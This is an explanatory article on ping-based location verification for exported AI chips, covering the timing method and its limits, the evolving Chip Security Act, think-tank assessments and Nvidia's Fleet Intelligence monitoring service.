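# Delay-based location verification of AI chips and how a covert program could defeat it

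## How a timed reply bounds a chip's location

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based location verification, checks roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply must have come from close by. Researchers have proposed the method for tracking AI chips, the specialised processors used in data centres to train and run large AI models.

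Interest in verifying chip locations comes from export controls. The United States has restricted foreign sales of its most advanced AI chips since October 2022, largely to keep them from China, and it continues to expand the rules. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported in mid-November on a rule that limits sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and adds a licence requirement for five more countries. These rules govern sales, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers them, has no dependable way to see where a chip goes once a foreign buyer has it.

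Estimates of how many controlled chips are smuggled into China vary widely. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a figure of about 100,000 for 2024, within a range from tens of thousands to a million. In one large case described in *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on 1 October 2026, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. Investigators in such cases worked backwards from shipping and payment records months or years later, and the chips themselves, according to the paper, "reported nothing".

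A regulator who knew where the chips were could send its few inspectors to the suspicious ones and trace the resellers behind them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare the timing check with site visits, video inspections and paperwork audits, and rate it highly effective and non-invasive. They also note that it works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. Even so, US lawmakers have included a location requirement in a bill, the Chip Security Act. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to run Nvidia's monitoring tool.

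### One check, step by step

The check depends on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and state with a cryptographic signature made using a secret key stored inside it. The manufacturer gives each chip its own key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip's key without seeing the secret key. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel already have much of the necessary technology, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security.

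The chip exchanges messages with a landmark, a trusted server at a known location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the exchange. The chip and the landmark open an encrypted connection over the internet. The landmark sends a challenge, a new and unpredictable number, and starts its clock. The chip signs a reply to that number and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock to get the round-trip time and checks the signature.

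The challenge must change each time, because otherwise the owner could record one good answer, move the chip abroad and leave an ordinary computer behind to replay the recording. The chip must also sign its answer so that no other device can stand in for it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) in effect treat the signature as the solution to the decoy problem, because the timing shows only where some machine is unless the verifier knows that the answer comes from the intended chip. The signature gives that assurance as long as nobody has copied the key into another device. The landmark does all the timing, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock, which its owner could tamper with.

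The measured delay includes the time the chip takes to compute its reply. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on secure AI computing, measured a full attestation of a server's processor together with an Nvidia H200 chip at 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031 seconds. In half of 1.16 seconds, light in optical fibre could travel almost three times around the Earth, and the standard deviation alone corresponds to about 3,000 km. A workable design therefore does the slow attestation beforehand and leaves only a small cryptographic operation for the timed part. Rajaraman and colleagues do this with a key that the chip and verifier agree on in advance, and put the chip's part of the timed step at about 10 microseconds, which corresponds to about one kilometre.

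### From time to distance

The round-trip time covers the journey out, the journey back and the chip's work in between. Half of it, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the farthest the chip can be from the landmark:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km/s, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum distance. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

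The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. A chip in the building next door can take 50 milliseconds to answer because a router is busy or because its owner has deliberately slowed the connection. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because the owner can lengthen it but cannot make it shorter than the time light needs for the trip. The fastest of many replies therefore gives the tightest limit. A verifier may also want to tighten the limit by subtracting an allowance for the chip's computing time. But Tee and Happel point out that if the owner makes the chip compute faster than the verifier assumed, the chip can be farther away than the calculated limit.

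The formula assumes a signal speed, and the figure for fibre is safe only if the signal travelled entirely through fibre. Radio and laser links, including those through satellites, run at close to 300,000 km/s, so an owner with such a link could in principle place the chip about 50% farther away than the formula allows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that worked out the method for AI chips in April 2024, considers this much harder than leasing a private fibre line. The signal would have to change from fibre to radio or laser and back again, and each change adds delay.

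A cautious verifier can instead calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum. Each millisecond then adds 150 km to the radius, and no technology can send a signal faster. But the same reply now gives a circle with a 50% larger radius, which reaches into forbidden territory more often, so more honest owners fail the check with chips that are where they should be. After some trials with real network timings, IAPS expects such failures quite often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases" (*Location Verification for AI Chips*).

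### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai

IAPS illustrates the arithmetic with two hypothetical chips and real timings between data centres. A Japanese company buys both chips, installs one in central Tokyo and resells the other to a restricted Chinese company, which runs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark to each is in Osaka. IAPS gives one-way times, which are half the round trip. The vacuum column uses the same formula with the higher speed of light in a vacuum.

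| Chip's true place | One-way time to Osaka | Round-trip time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 9.33 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km |

The Tokyo reply shows that the chip was within 933 km of Osaka when it answered, which rules out Shanghai, some 1,360 km away, and the rest of China. It does not show that the chip was in Tokyo or even in Japan, because the circle also covers South Korea and part of North Korea. IAPS considers North Korea implausible because the country has so little connection to the global internet that a chip there would be unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds, and its network address and route would look odd. This argument is sensible but weaker than the limit set by the speed of light. On a map, the circle also includes a strip of Russia's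 Pacific coast east of Vladivostok, so this one reply rules out China but not every restricted country.

If we assume signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip that really is in Tokyo fails the check, because its circle grows to a radius of about 1,400 km and includes Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo, which IAPS left out for the sake of the exercise, would solve the problem, since a reply within one or two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km even at that speed.

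The verifier learns from the Shanghai reply only that the chip could be in China. The 4,848 km circle covers all of Japan as well as China, and a chip in Tokyo on a badly congested line could have produced the same delay. IAPS concludes that the chip warrants further investigation, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

### Why the internet stretches distances

Both limits in the example exceed the true distances. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, less than half the calculated 933 km, and the Shanghai limit is more than three times the true distance. Internet routes depend on commercial agreements between network operators, available cables and current congestion, and depend little on distance. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to a server in New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. IAPS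 also found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

Detours loosen the upper limit without making it false, and an honest chip on a roundabout route can fail for that reason alone. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through exercises with the IAPS method and identifies frequent false alarms as the method's main problem. One remedy is calibration, in which landmarks time each other to measure how slow the network usually is in a region, then convert delay into distance at that slower rate. O'Gara and colleagues list several such schemes. The calibrated estimate is more accurate for ordinary traffic, but it loses the physical guarantee, because a chip on an unusually direct line will seem nearer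 than it is. Dark fibre, which is optical fibre leased for private use, provides such a line.

### Excluding a country and finding a chip

IAPS distinguishes two uses of the same measurements. Pinpointing means finding a chip with no prior idea of where it is. An exclusion test shows only that the chip cannot be in a forbidden place. Enforcing an export ban requires just the exclusion test, which is much easier.

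Suppose a landmark in a permitted country is 1,000 km from the nearest forbidden territory. Assuming signals travel at fibre speed, a round trip of less than 10 milliseconds excludes that territory, so one landmark and one comparison are enough. The verifier sets a time limit and treats any slower reply as a failure, so a smuggler gains nothing by adding delay. Under the rule O'Gara and colleagues give, the regulator can assume that a chip is in a restricted location if the measurements cannot rule that out. However, raising the limit to spare honest chips on slow lines can let a smuggler use a relay, which is fibre that carries the messages on from a permitted place to a chip somewhere else. The gap between the limit and the fastest honest reply is the timing slack, and Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that each millisecond of it hides about 100 km of relay.

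To pinpoint a chip, a verifier combines the circles, or more elaborate estimates, from several landmarks into one region. Every detour in a signal's route distorts the result, and here an owner can benefit from delay, because slowing replies to some landmarks but not others shifts the estimated position. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delay moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Someone who controls landmarks can also shift the estimate. In another study that IAPS cites, false readings from a third of the landmarks moved it by about 700 km. IAPS therefore hesitates to recommend landmarks inside the countries most likely to cheat, although they would make the measurements more precise.

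Alpay and Alpay ran both kinds of measurement on rented Nvidia chips. For a machine with a claimed site in Sofia, Bulgaria, timings to 30 landmarks gave a tightest circle with a radius of 3,168 km. That excluded nine other cities, including Tokyo, Mumbai and New York, but not Reykjavik. In a separate run on a B200 chip, they timed the server from 169 measurement points around the world and discarded one physically impossible reading. The nearest point got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 km of it. Together, the readings excluded all 11 false locations tested and placed the server within 44 km of its claimed site. Precision was better where landmarks were denser. For an older V100 chip, whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away, the same method came within 270 km. All the runs timed the server around the chip, with no signed reply from the chip itself,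 and nobody was trying to deceive the measurers, so the figures describe what the network allows when the operator is honest.

IAPS estimates that several dozen landmark servers worldwide would give good coverage for ruling out that a chip is in a restricted country, with a few per continent where restricted countries are far away and about one per major city or subregion in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

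The coarse location estimate also helps with privacy, and a timed reply carries no information about what the chip is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in policy enforcement, describes a more private version in which the chip could start the exchange without identifying itself to the landmark, and afterwards certify only that it is in an allowable area.

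### Why not satellite positioning or IP addresses

GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, while timing is accurate only to tens to hundreds of kilometres. But a GPS receiver works out its own position from outside signals, and the civilian signals are unencrypted. Researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. The signals also penetrate data centres poorly. IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, fail for a similar reason, since a proxy server or virtual private network can replace the real address with another. Because of these weaknesses, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot used delay in *CPV* to verify the locations of ordinary internet users. O'Gara and colleagues still see a use for newer satellite services with authenticated signals, such as Europe's Galileo, for chips close to a restricted border, though the chips' owners would have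 to install antennas.

### Whom the check has to withstand

How strong the check must be depends on who is trying to beat it. CNAS distinguishes three settings, which IAPS applies to chip location. A minimally adversarial owner, typically a US technology company, spends little on evasion and is very averse to discovery. A covertly adversarial owner, which might be a shell company or a firm with ties to a hostile government, will spend substantial sums but wants to stay hidden. An openly adversarial owner spends very heavily and does not mind being discovered. IAPS gives rogue states and their intelligence agencies as examples of this last group.

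Beyond catching smuggling, several authors also want to use the timing check to hold states to future international agreements on AI, which might limit how much computing power anyone uses to develop dangerous systems. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test the tools first, and think the check could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates two to four years and describes the precision as relatively low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), from the US policy research institute RAND, sets a demanding goal for verifiers, who should be able to establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips, even when a state is determined to conceal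 them.

A covert program is a state-backed effort to gather and use AI chips secretly, in breach of export controls or an agreement. It has the budget and laboratories of an openly adversarial state but, like a covertly adversarial firm, needs secrecy, so a failed check that leads to an inspection is a real loss to it. IAPS thinks the timing check would probably deter covertly adversarial owners, who would struggle to keep their false locations plausible all the time, but would mostly raise costs for openly adversarial ones and catch an occasional mistake. These two judgements lead to different predictions for a covert program, which can pay for a convincing deception and still wants one.

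## The Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced data-centre AI chips sent abroad. A timed check against a landmark would satisfy it, but so would an on-site audit or, for some owners, a periodic declaration that no chip is missing. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress had not yet passed that year's defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

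### From a House bill to the defence bill

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May 2025. Four Republicans, including Huizenga, and four Democrats initially sponsored it, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the Senate companion.

Two more drafts followed that summer. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) is a marked-up copy from 15 July that runs the old and new wording together, so readers can still make out parts of the original. In late August, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) recast the bill as an amendment to that year's defence bill. It was a discussion draft, with the drafters' questions still in brackets ("What is the record that is required to be maintained?"). The Chip Security Act did not become law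 that year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a vote of 42 to 0. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published on the afternoon of the vote, reports a voice vote instead but also describes support from both parties.

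Huizenga then tried again to attach the Act to the defence bill, this time with a longer text dated 28 June (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). By mid-July lawmakers were pushing to add the Act to the bill along with two other measures aimed at China, and Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

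A scandal at Nvidia helped the chip measures in November. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and got the job back 11 days later. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus in Congress to limit chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Attaching the measures to the defence bill could also avoid a presidential veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump wants the military spending and so would have to sign almost anything attached to it.

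On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). People familiar with the talks said that the bills had changed only slightly and that leaders would probably release the final text within days, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. The article adds that the White House often presses for last edits at this stage. If the changes are minor, the June 2026 amendment is a fair guide to what Congress will vote on.

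### How the text changed

| Provision | 2025 texts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days after enactment in the original; one year from the July draft on | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and proposed rules after 270 |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
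| Report of diversion | Commerce must require it from licence holders | Commerce may require it |
| Later improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | 7 days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice to Congress |

The change in the second row matters most for a timing check. The August 2025 text called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The June 2026 text calls for one that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to one of the "destinations of concern". These are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Commerce Secretary names. An exclusion test is enough to meet the newer requirement, whereas the older one concerned the chip's location.

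The 2026 wording also covers fewer transfers. If a licensed buyer in Malaysia passes its chips to an unlicensed firm in Thailand, the chips are in the wrong location under the 2025 wording. Under the 2026 wording, a check built to the minimum standard would not reveal the transfer unless the Secretary had added Thailand to the list, though the transfer could still break other export rules.

#### Which chips

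The bill identifies chips by export control classification numbers, the codes in the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the May 2025 Senate version as covering codes 3A090 and 4A090, which apply to advanced AI chips and to computers containing them. The July 2025 House draft also includes two related codes, 3A001.z and 4A003.z, for products listed under other headings. The June 2026 amendment adds 5A002.z and "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", so that a manufacturer could not avoid the rule with a small redesign.

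All the later texts apply the duty only to data-centre products. The June amendment requires the Secretary to "routinely modify" the definition to keep it limited to those products, and it excludes central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic. Graphics cards sold for gaming therefore fall outside the duty, even if someone later installs a thousand of them in a data centre. The amendment also exempts every chip in the United States, so chips that a smuggler buys from an American reseller and flies abroad might lack the mechanism, unless the manufacturer had put it in all its products, which is simpler if the mechanism is only software.

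#### What counts as a mechanism

Every version defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". (Firmware is the low-level software built into a device.) The July 2025 draft appears to have added the examples that follow this phrase, and the later texts keep them with small changes. Under the June 2026 wording they are:

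- "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the chip's approved destination;
- periodic attestations by a company with its headquarters in the United States, by its subsidiary, or by another entity the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that can demonstrate "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

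"Attestation" in this list means a company's signed statement, not the cryptographic proof that a chip produces. The American company must also keep "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of its chips, and the June text extends this requirement beyond operation to repair and disposal. The 2025 texts called the signed statements certifications and accepted them only from American companies and their subsidiaries.

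Commerce chooses among the options, and the June amendment allows requirements to "vary by geographical region and by party". A large American cloud company might only have to sign statements, while a reseller in Southeast Asia might have to connect its chips to landmarks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said shortly before Huang's appearance at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill does not require that, and Commerce could implement it entirely through audits and statements, without building any landmarks.

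#### Deadlines

The original 180-day deadline became a year within two months of the bill's introduction. The March 2026 committee text kept the year but applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). By June, the text applied the requirement "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary sends to Congress in the 210-day report. A Secretary who doubted the technology could therefore recommend, and then require, very little. Every version also limits the first requirement to methods that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

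If the president signs the bill in the second half of December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the proposed rules in September and the final rule in December. The Secretary would have until December 2028 to study possible improvements and up to two more years to require any of them, so a stronger check might not arrive until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates the bill allows. Rehman argues that the periods are far too long and urges people to press Commerce to move faster than it must.

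The study due in 2028 would cover evasion. Since 2025, the bill's texts have required the Secretary to include "an estimate of the expected costs to implement at-scale methods to tamper with" the chips or otherwise circumvent the mechanisms. The June amendment adds support for research on updating threat models. This work would come a year after the first rule, so Commerce would choose its first mechanisms before it had to estimate the cost of defeating them.

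#### The duty to report

The August 2025 text required export licence holders to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip "is in a location other than the location specified in the application", that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to. The June 2026 amendment says only that the final rule "may include a reporting requirement".

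If Commerce uses that power, though, the new reporting trigger is stricter. A report would be due whenever the mechanisms "fail to confirm that any covered integrated circuit product has not been illegally diverted", after a reasonable time to check or repair them. A chip that stops responding gives its seller no credible information that it has moved, so the 2025 duty might never apply. Under the 2026 wording, the failure to respond would itself be reportable. The June text also lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip, and demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The 2025 texts let Commerce demand such information only from licence holders.

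#### Kill switches, geofencing and hardware

From July 2025 on, the texts contain a rule of construction, a clause telling courts and officials how to read the law. Under the June 2026 version, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. The word "meaningfully" was added in 2026 and allows for mechanisms that add some small risk.

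The clause limits only what this law orders. It does not stop manufacturers from adding such a feature by choice, and a separate line preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. But under a rule written to implement the Act, a chip that fails its location check would probably keep running as before.

The 2025 texts also ruled out mandating a "hardware-based location verification mechanism". A chip company could have argued that a ping-based check was hardware-based because it relies on a secret key stored in the chip. The June 2026 clause excludes only a mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware", so Commerce can still use keys that chips already contain.

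### Arguments over the bill

The sponsors present the bill as a way to make exports safe enough to continue. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says that if the United States is to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military. The 2025 drafts also offer the industry a possible benefit, stating that better detection could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. The June 2026 amendment would have the Secretary recommend where export controls could be loosened for chips with the mechanisms.

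The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-leads the bill, later said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The dispute is partly about whether chips need a redesign. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the objection that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. It also quotes James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, who replies that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. IAPS estimated that the work could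 take as little as six months, about as long as the original bill allowed.

Under the current text, a company that couldn't make the timing check work could ask Commerce to accept audits, so it is hard to argue that the requirement is infeasible. It is fairer to call the timing check untested, because when Alpay and Alpay timed Nvidia servers from around the world, the operators were honest and the chips themselves did not sign anything.

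Another objection is that knowing a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional cloud or be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. According to the article, useful tracking would need vast infrastructure and a degree of international cooperation that does not exist. The Singapore example shows a real gap that timing measurements cannot close. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the same package, addresses this gap more directly. According to Faisal, it targets Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

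Opponents also call location tracking a security and privacy risk because, they argue, any remote check resembles spyware or a back door. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, replies that the software would confirm a chip's approximate region and reveal nothing about the models or data on it. It adds that operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, so the new information is small by comparison. This is convincing for the timed reply itself, but the firmware that handles the reply adds code that an attacker could probe. The June amendment accordingly orders a study of whether the mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities. The Fund's answer also doesn't address the risk from the national record, which would list the location and user of every advanced chip abroad and so be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

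Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on audits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits. The objection is sound, but Commerce could address it in its rules without changing the Act. Others wanted to keep the subject out of the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued in mid-November that leaving it out would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

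### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, published the most sustained independent assessment of the options. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and finds ping-based verification and physical inspection the most feasible. It rates ping-based checks as more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, inventory software, video inspections and inspections of chips that owners mail in. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an owner could stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

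CSET recommends a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The verifier can time replies from every connected chip as often as it likes, but a slow reply doesn't by itself prove that a chip has been moved. An inspector can confirm whether it has by visiting the site, though inspectors can't visit every site.

CSET concludes that location verification would improve enforcement "by generating leads and imposing costs on chip smugglers", but that it has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and have had too little attention. AI Frontiers is more hopeful. It describes the check as an extra layer of defence, and argues that an owner who slows a chip's replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which could alert regulators. However, IAPS's trials suggest that a cautious verifier might see wide ranges for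 honest owners' chips in more than half of cases. Inspectors would then have many leads and little basis for choosing which to pursue first.

CSET recommends that one entity, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, should know where each chip is supposed to be and be responsible for reporting when it is elsewhere, even after the chip has changed hands several times. This addresses a weakness in the 2025 drafts, which placed the reporting duty on the licence holder. A licence holder that has resold a chip may no longer know where it is, and one involved in smuggling has a strong incentive not to report it.

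The second is that a third party certified by BIS should run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. A chip maker running them would have a conflict of interest, because it would be policing its own customers and could lose sales with each diversion it found. The June 2026 amendment requires the landmark server to be "trusted" but does not say who should operate it.

CSET proposes that regulators first let each responsible company choose its own form of verification while the industry tests the options. BIS could then mandate whichever worked best or leave the choice open. The June amendment permits this sequence, since it allows different mechanisms for different parties at first and improvements later. A state trying to hide chips could move them most easily during the initial period, because it could route purchases through the companies with the weakest method.

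### What the system would cost to run

The published cost estimates differ mainly in the number and price of landmarks. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system with several dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, as Transformer reports it, calls for 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is the range Avellar and Grunewald give for the landmark network. They put the firmware at less than $1 million more.

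The two IAPS figures are inconsistent. At $25,000 each, 40 landmarks would use up $1 million in a single year, so the 2024 estimate must have been based on much cheaper servers. The later figure is safer for planning and agrees better with CSET's judgment that location verification would come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

CSET's recommended system should cost more than the landmarks and firmware that IAPS priced, because it also needs servers to collect the reports, a certified operator to run them and inspectors to visit suspicious sites. A landmark network costs about the same whether it checks ten thousand chips or a million, while the cost of inspections rises with the number of sites. CSET therefore expects ping-based checks to become the better value in the long term as more chips go into use.

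Even the top of the IAPS range, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the trade the system would monitor. It equals $12.50 per chip for a million exported chips, and about 4% of the value of the servers in the $300 million California smuggling case. The June amendment provides no money for the system and does not specify whether the government, the chip makers or their customers would pay.

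## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service for monitoring data-centre chips. The operator installs a small program on each server that sends data about the chips to Nvidia over the internet. Nvidia displays the data on a web dashboard, which can also show the chips' location. The service was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require it for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. Because Fleet Intelligence runs on chips already in use, it is an early example of how the software option in the Chip Security Act might work.

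### From a demonstration to a product

The timing check had already run on existing chips before Nvidia offered customers a version. In 2025 Transformer reported a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies use for training. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. Transformer suggests that a verifier could therefore use existing infrastructure and avoid much of the cost of the 100 to 500 dedicated servers in IAPS's later estimate. But the verifier must trust the cloud company about where the program is running, and other work on the same machine can delay the clock readings, which loosens the calculated limit on the chip's distance. Transformer does not name the team or give any timings, so its report supports only the conclusion that an H100 can take part in such a check without new hardware.

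Nvidia had a commercial reason to be wary of the idea. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US limits. According to Transformer, the American tracking bill, introduced in Congress two months earlier, contributed to China's concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors and that both would be bad ideas. A timing check needs neither, because a landmark can time a reply without being able to control the chip. But according to Transformer, Nvidia saw back doors and tracking as the same problem, since both could make foreign customers distrust its products and buy elsewhere.

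By December 2025 Nvidia had its own "location verification technology". The company told Wccftech that it had developed and privately demonstrated the technology, which indicates the country where a chip is operating, and that it was beginning to offer it to customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as a possible deterrent to smuggling, but noted that operators had to opt in. Nvidia put "Opt-In" in the title of its own blog post. The company was then inviting customers to join an early-access programme called GPU Health, and its sign-up page promoted better uptime and fault detection without mentioning location.

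Representative Foster said that Nvidia privately told him chip tracking was feasible. This is easy to believe, because Nvidia had already told the press about a working version when he spoke publicly in 2026. But Nvidia may have meant only software that shows which country a willing customer's chips are in, which is much easier to build than a check that an unwilling customer can't fool.

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free and under its present name, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Nvidia says the service now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. For comparison, Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own DGX Cloud.

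### The agent, the telemetry and the attestation service

Nvidia calls the program on the operator's server the agent. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent only reads data and can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects. A customer worried about a hidden kill switch can therefore examine the agent's code, but that reveals nothing about the chip's firmware. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent should use less than 1% of the processor's capacity and under 500 megabytes of memory.

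The agent regularly sends telemetry (data about the state of the machine). Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what it includes. Some items describe the server and rarely change, such as its public IP address and each chip's serial number and firmware version. Others are repeated measurements of temperature, power, errors and workload.

The workload measurements reveal more than a timed reply does. They include how much of the time the chip's tensor cores (its circuits for AI arithmetic) are busy and the numerical precision they are using. Nvidia recommends one of these figures for tuning models that run at reduced precision. Anyone who can see the data could therefore tell how heavily an operator uses its chips, and perhaps whether it is training models or only running them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's assurance that a location check reveals nothing about a customer's models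 or data applies to a timing check alone, and is harder to extend to a monitoring service that includes one.

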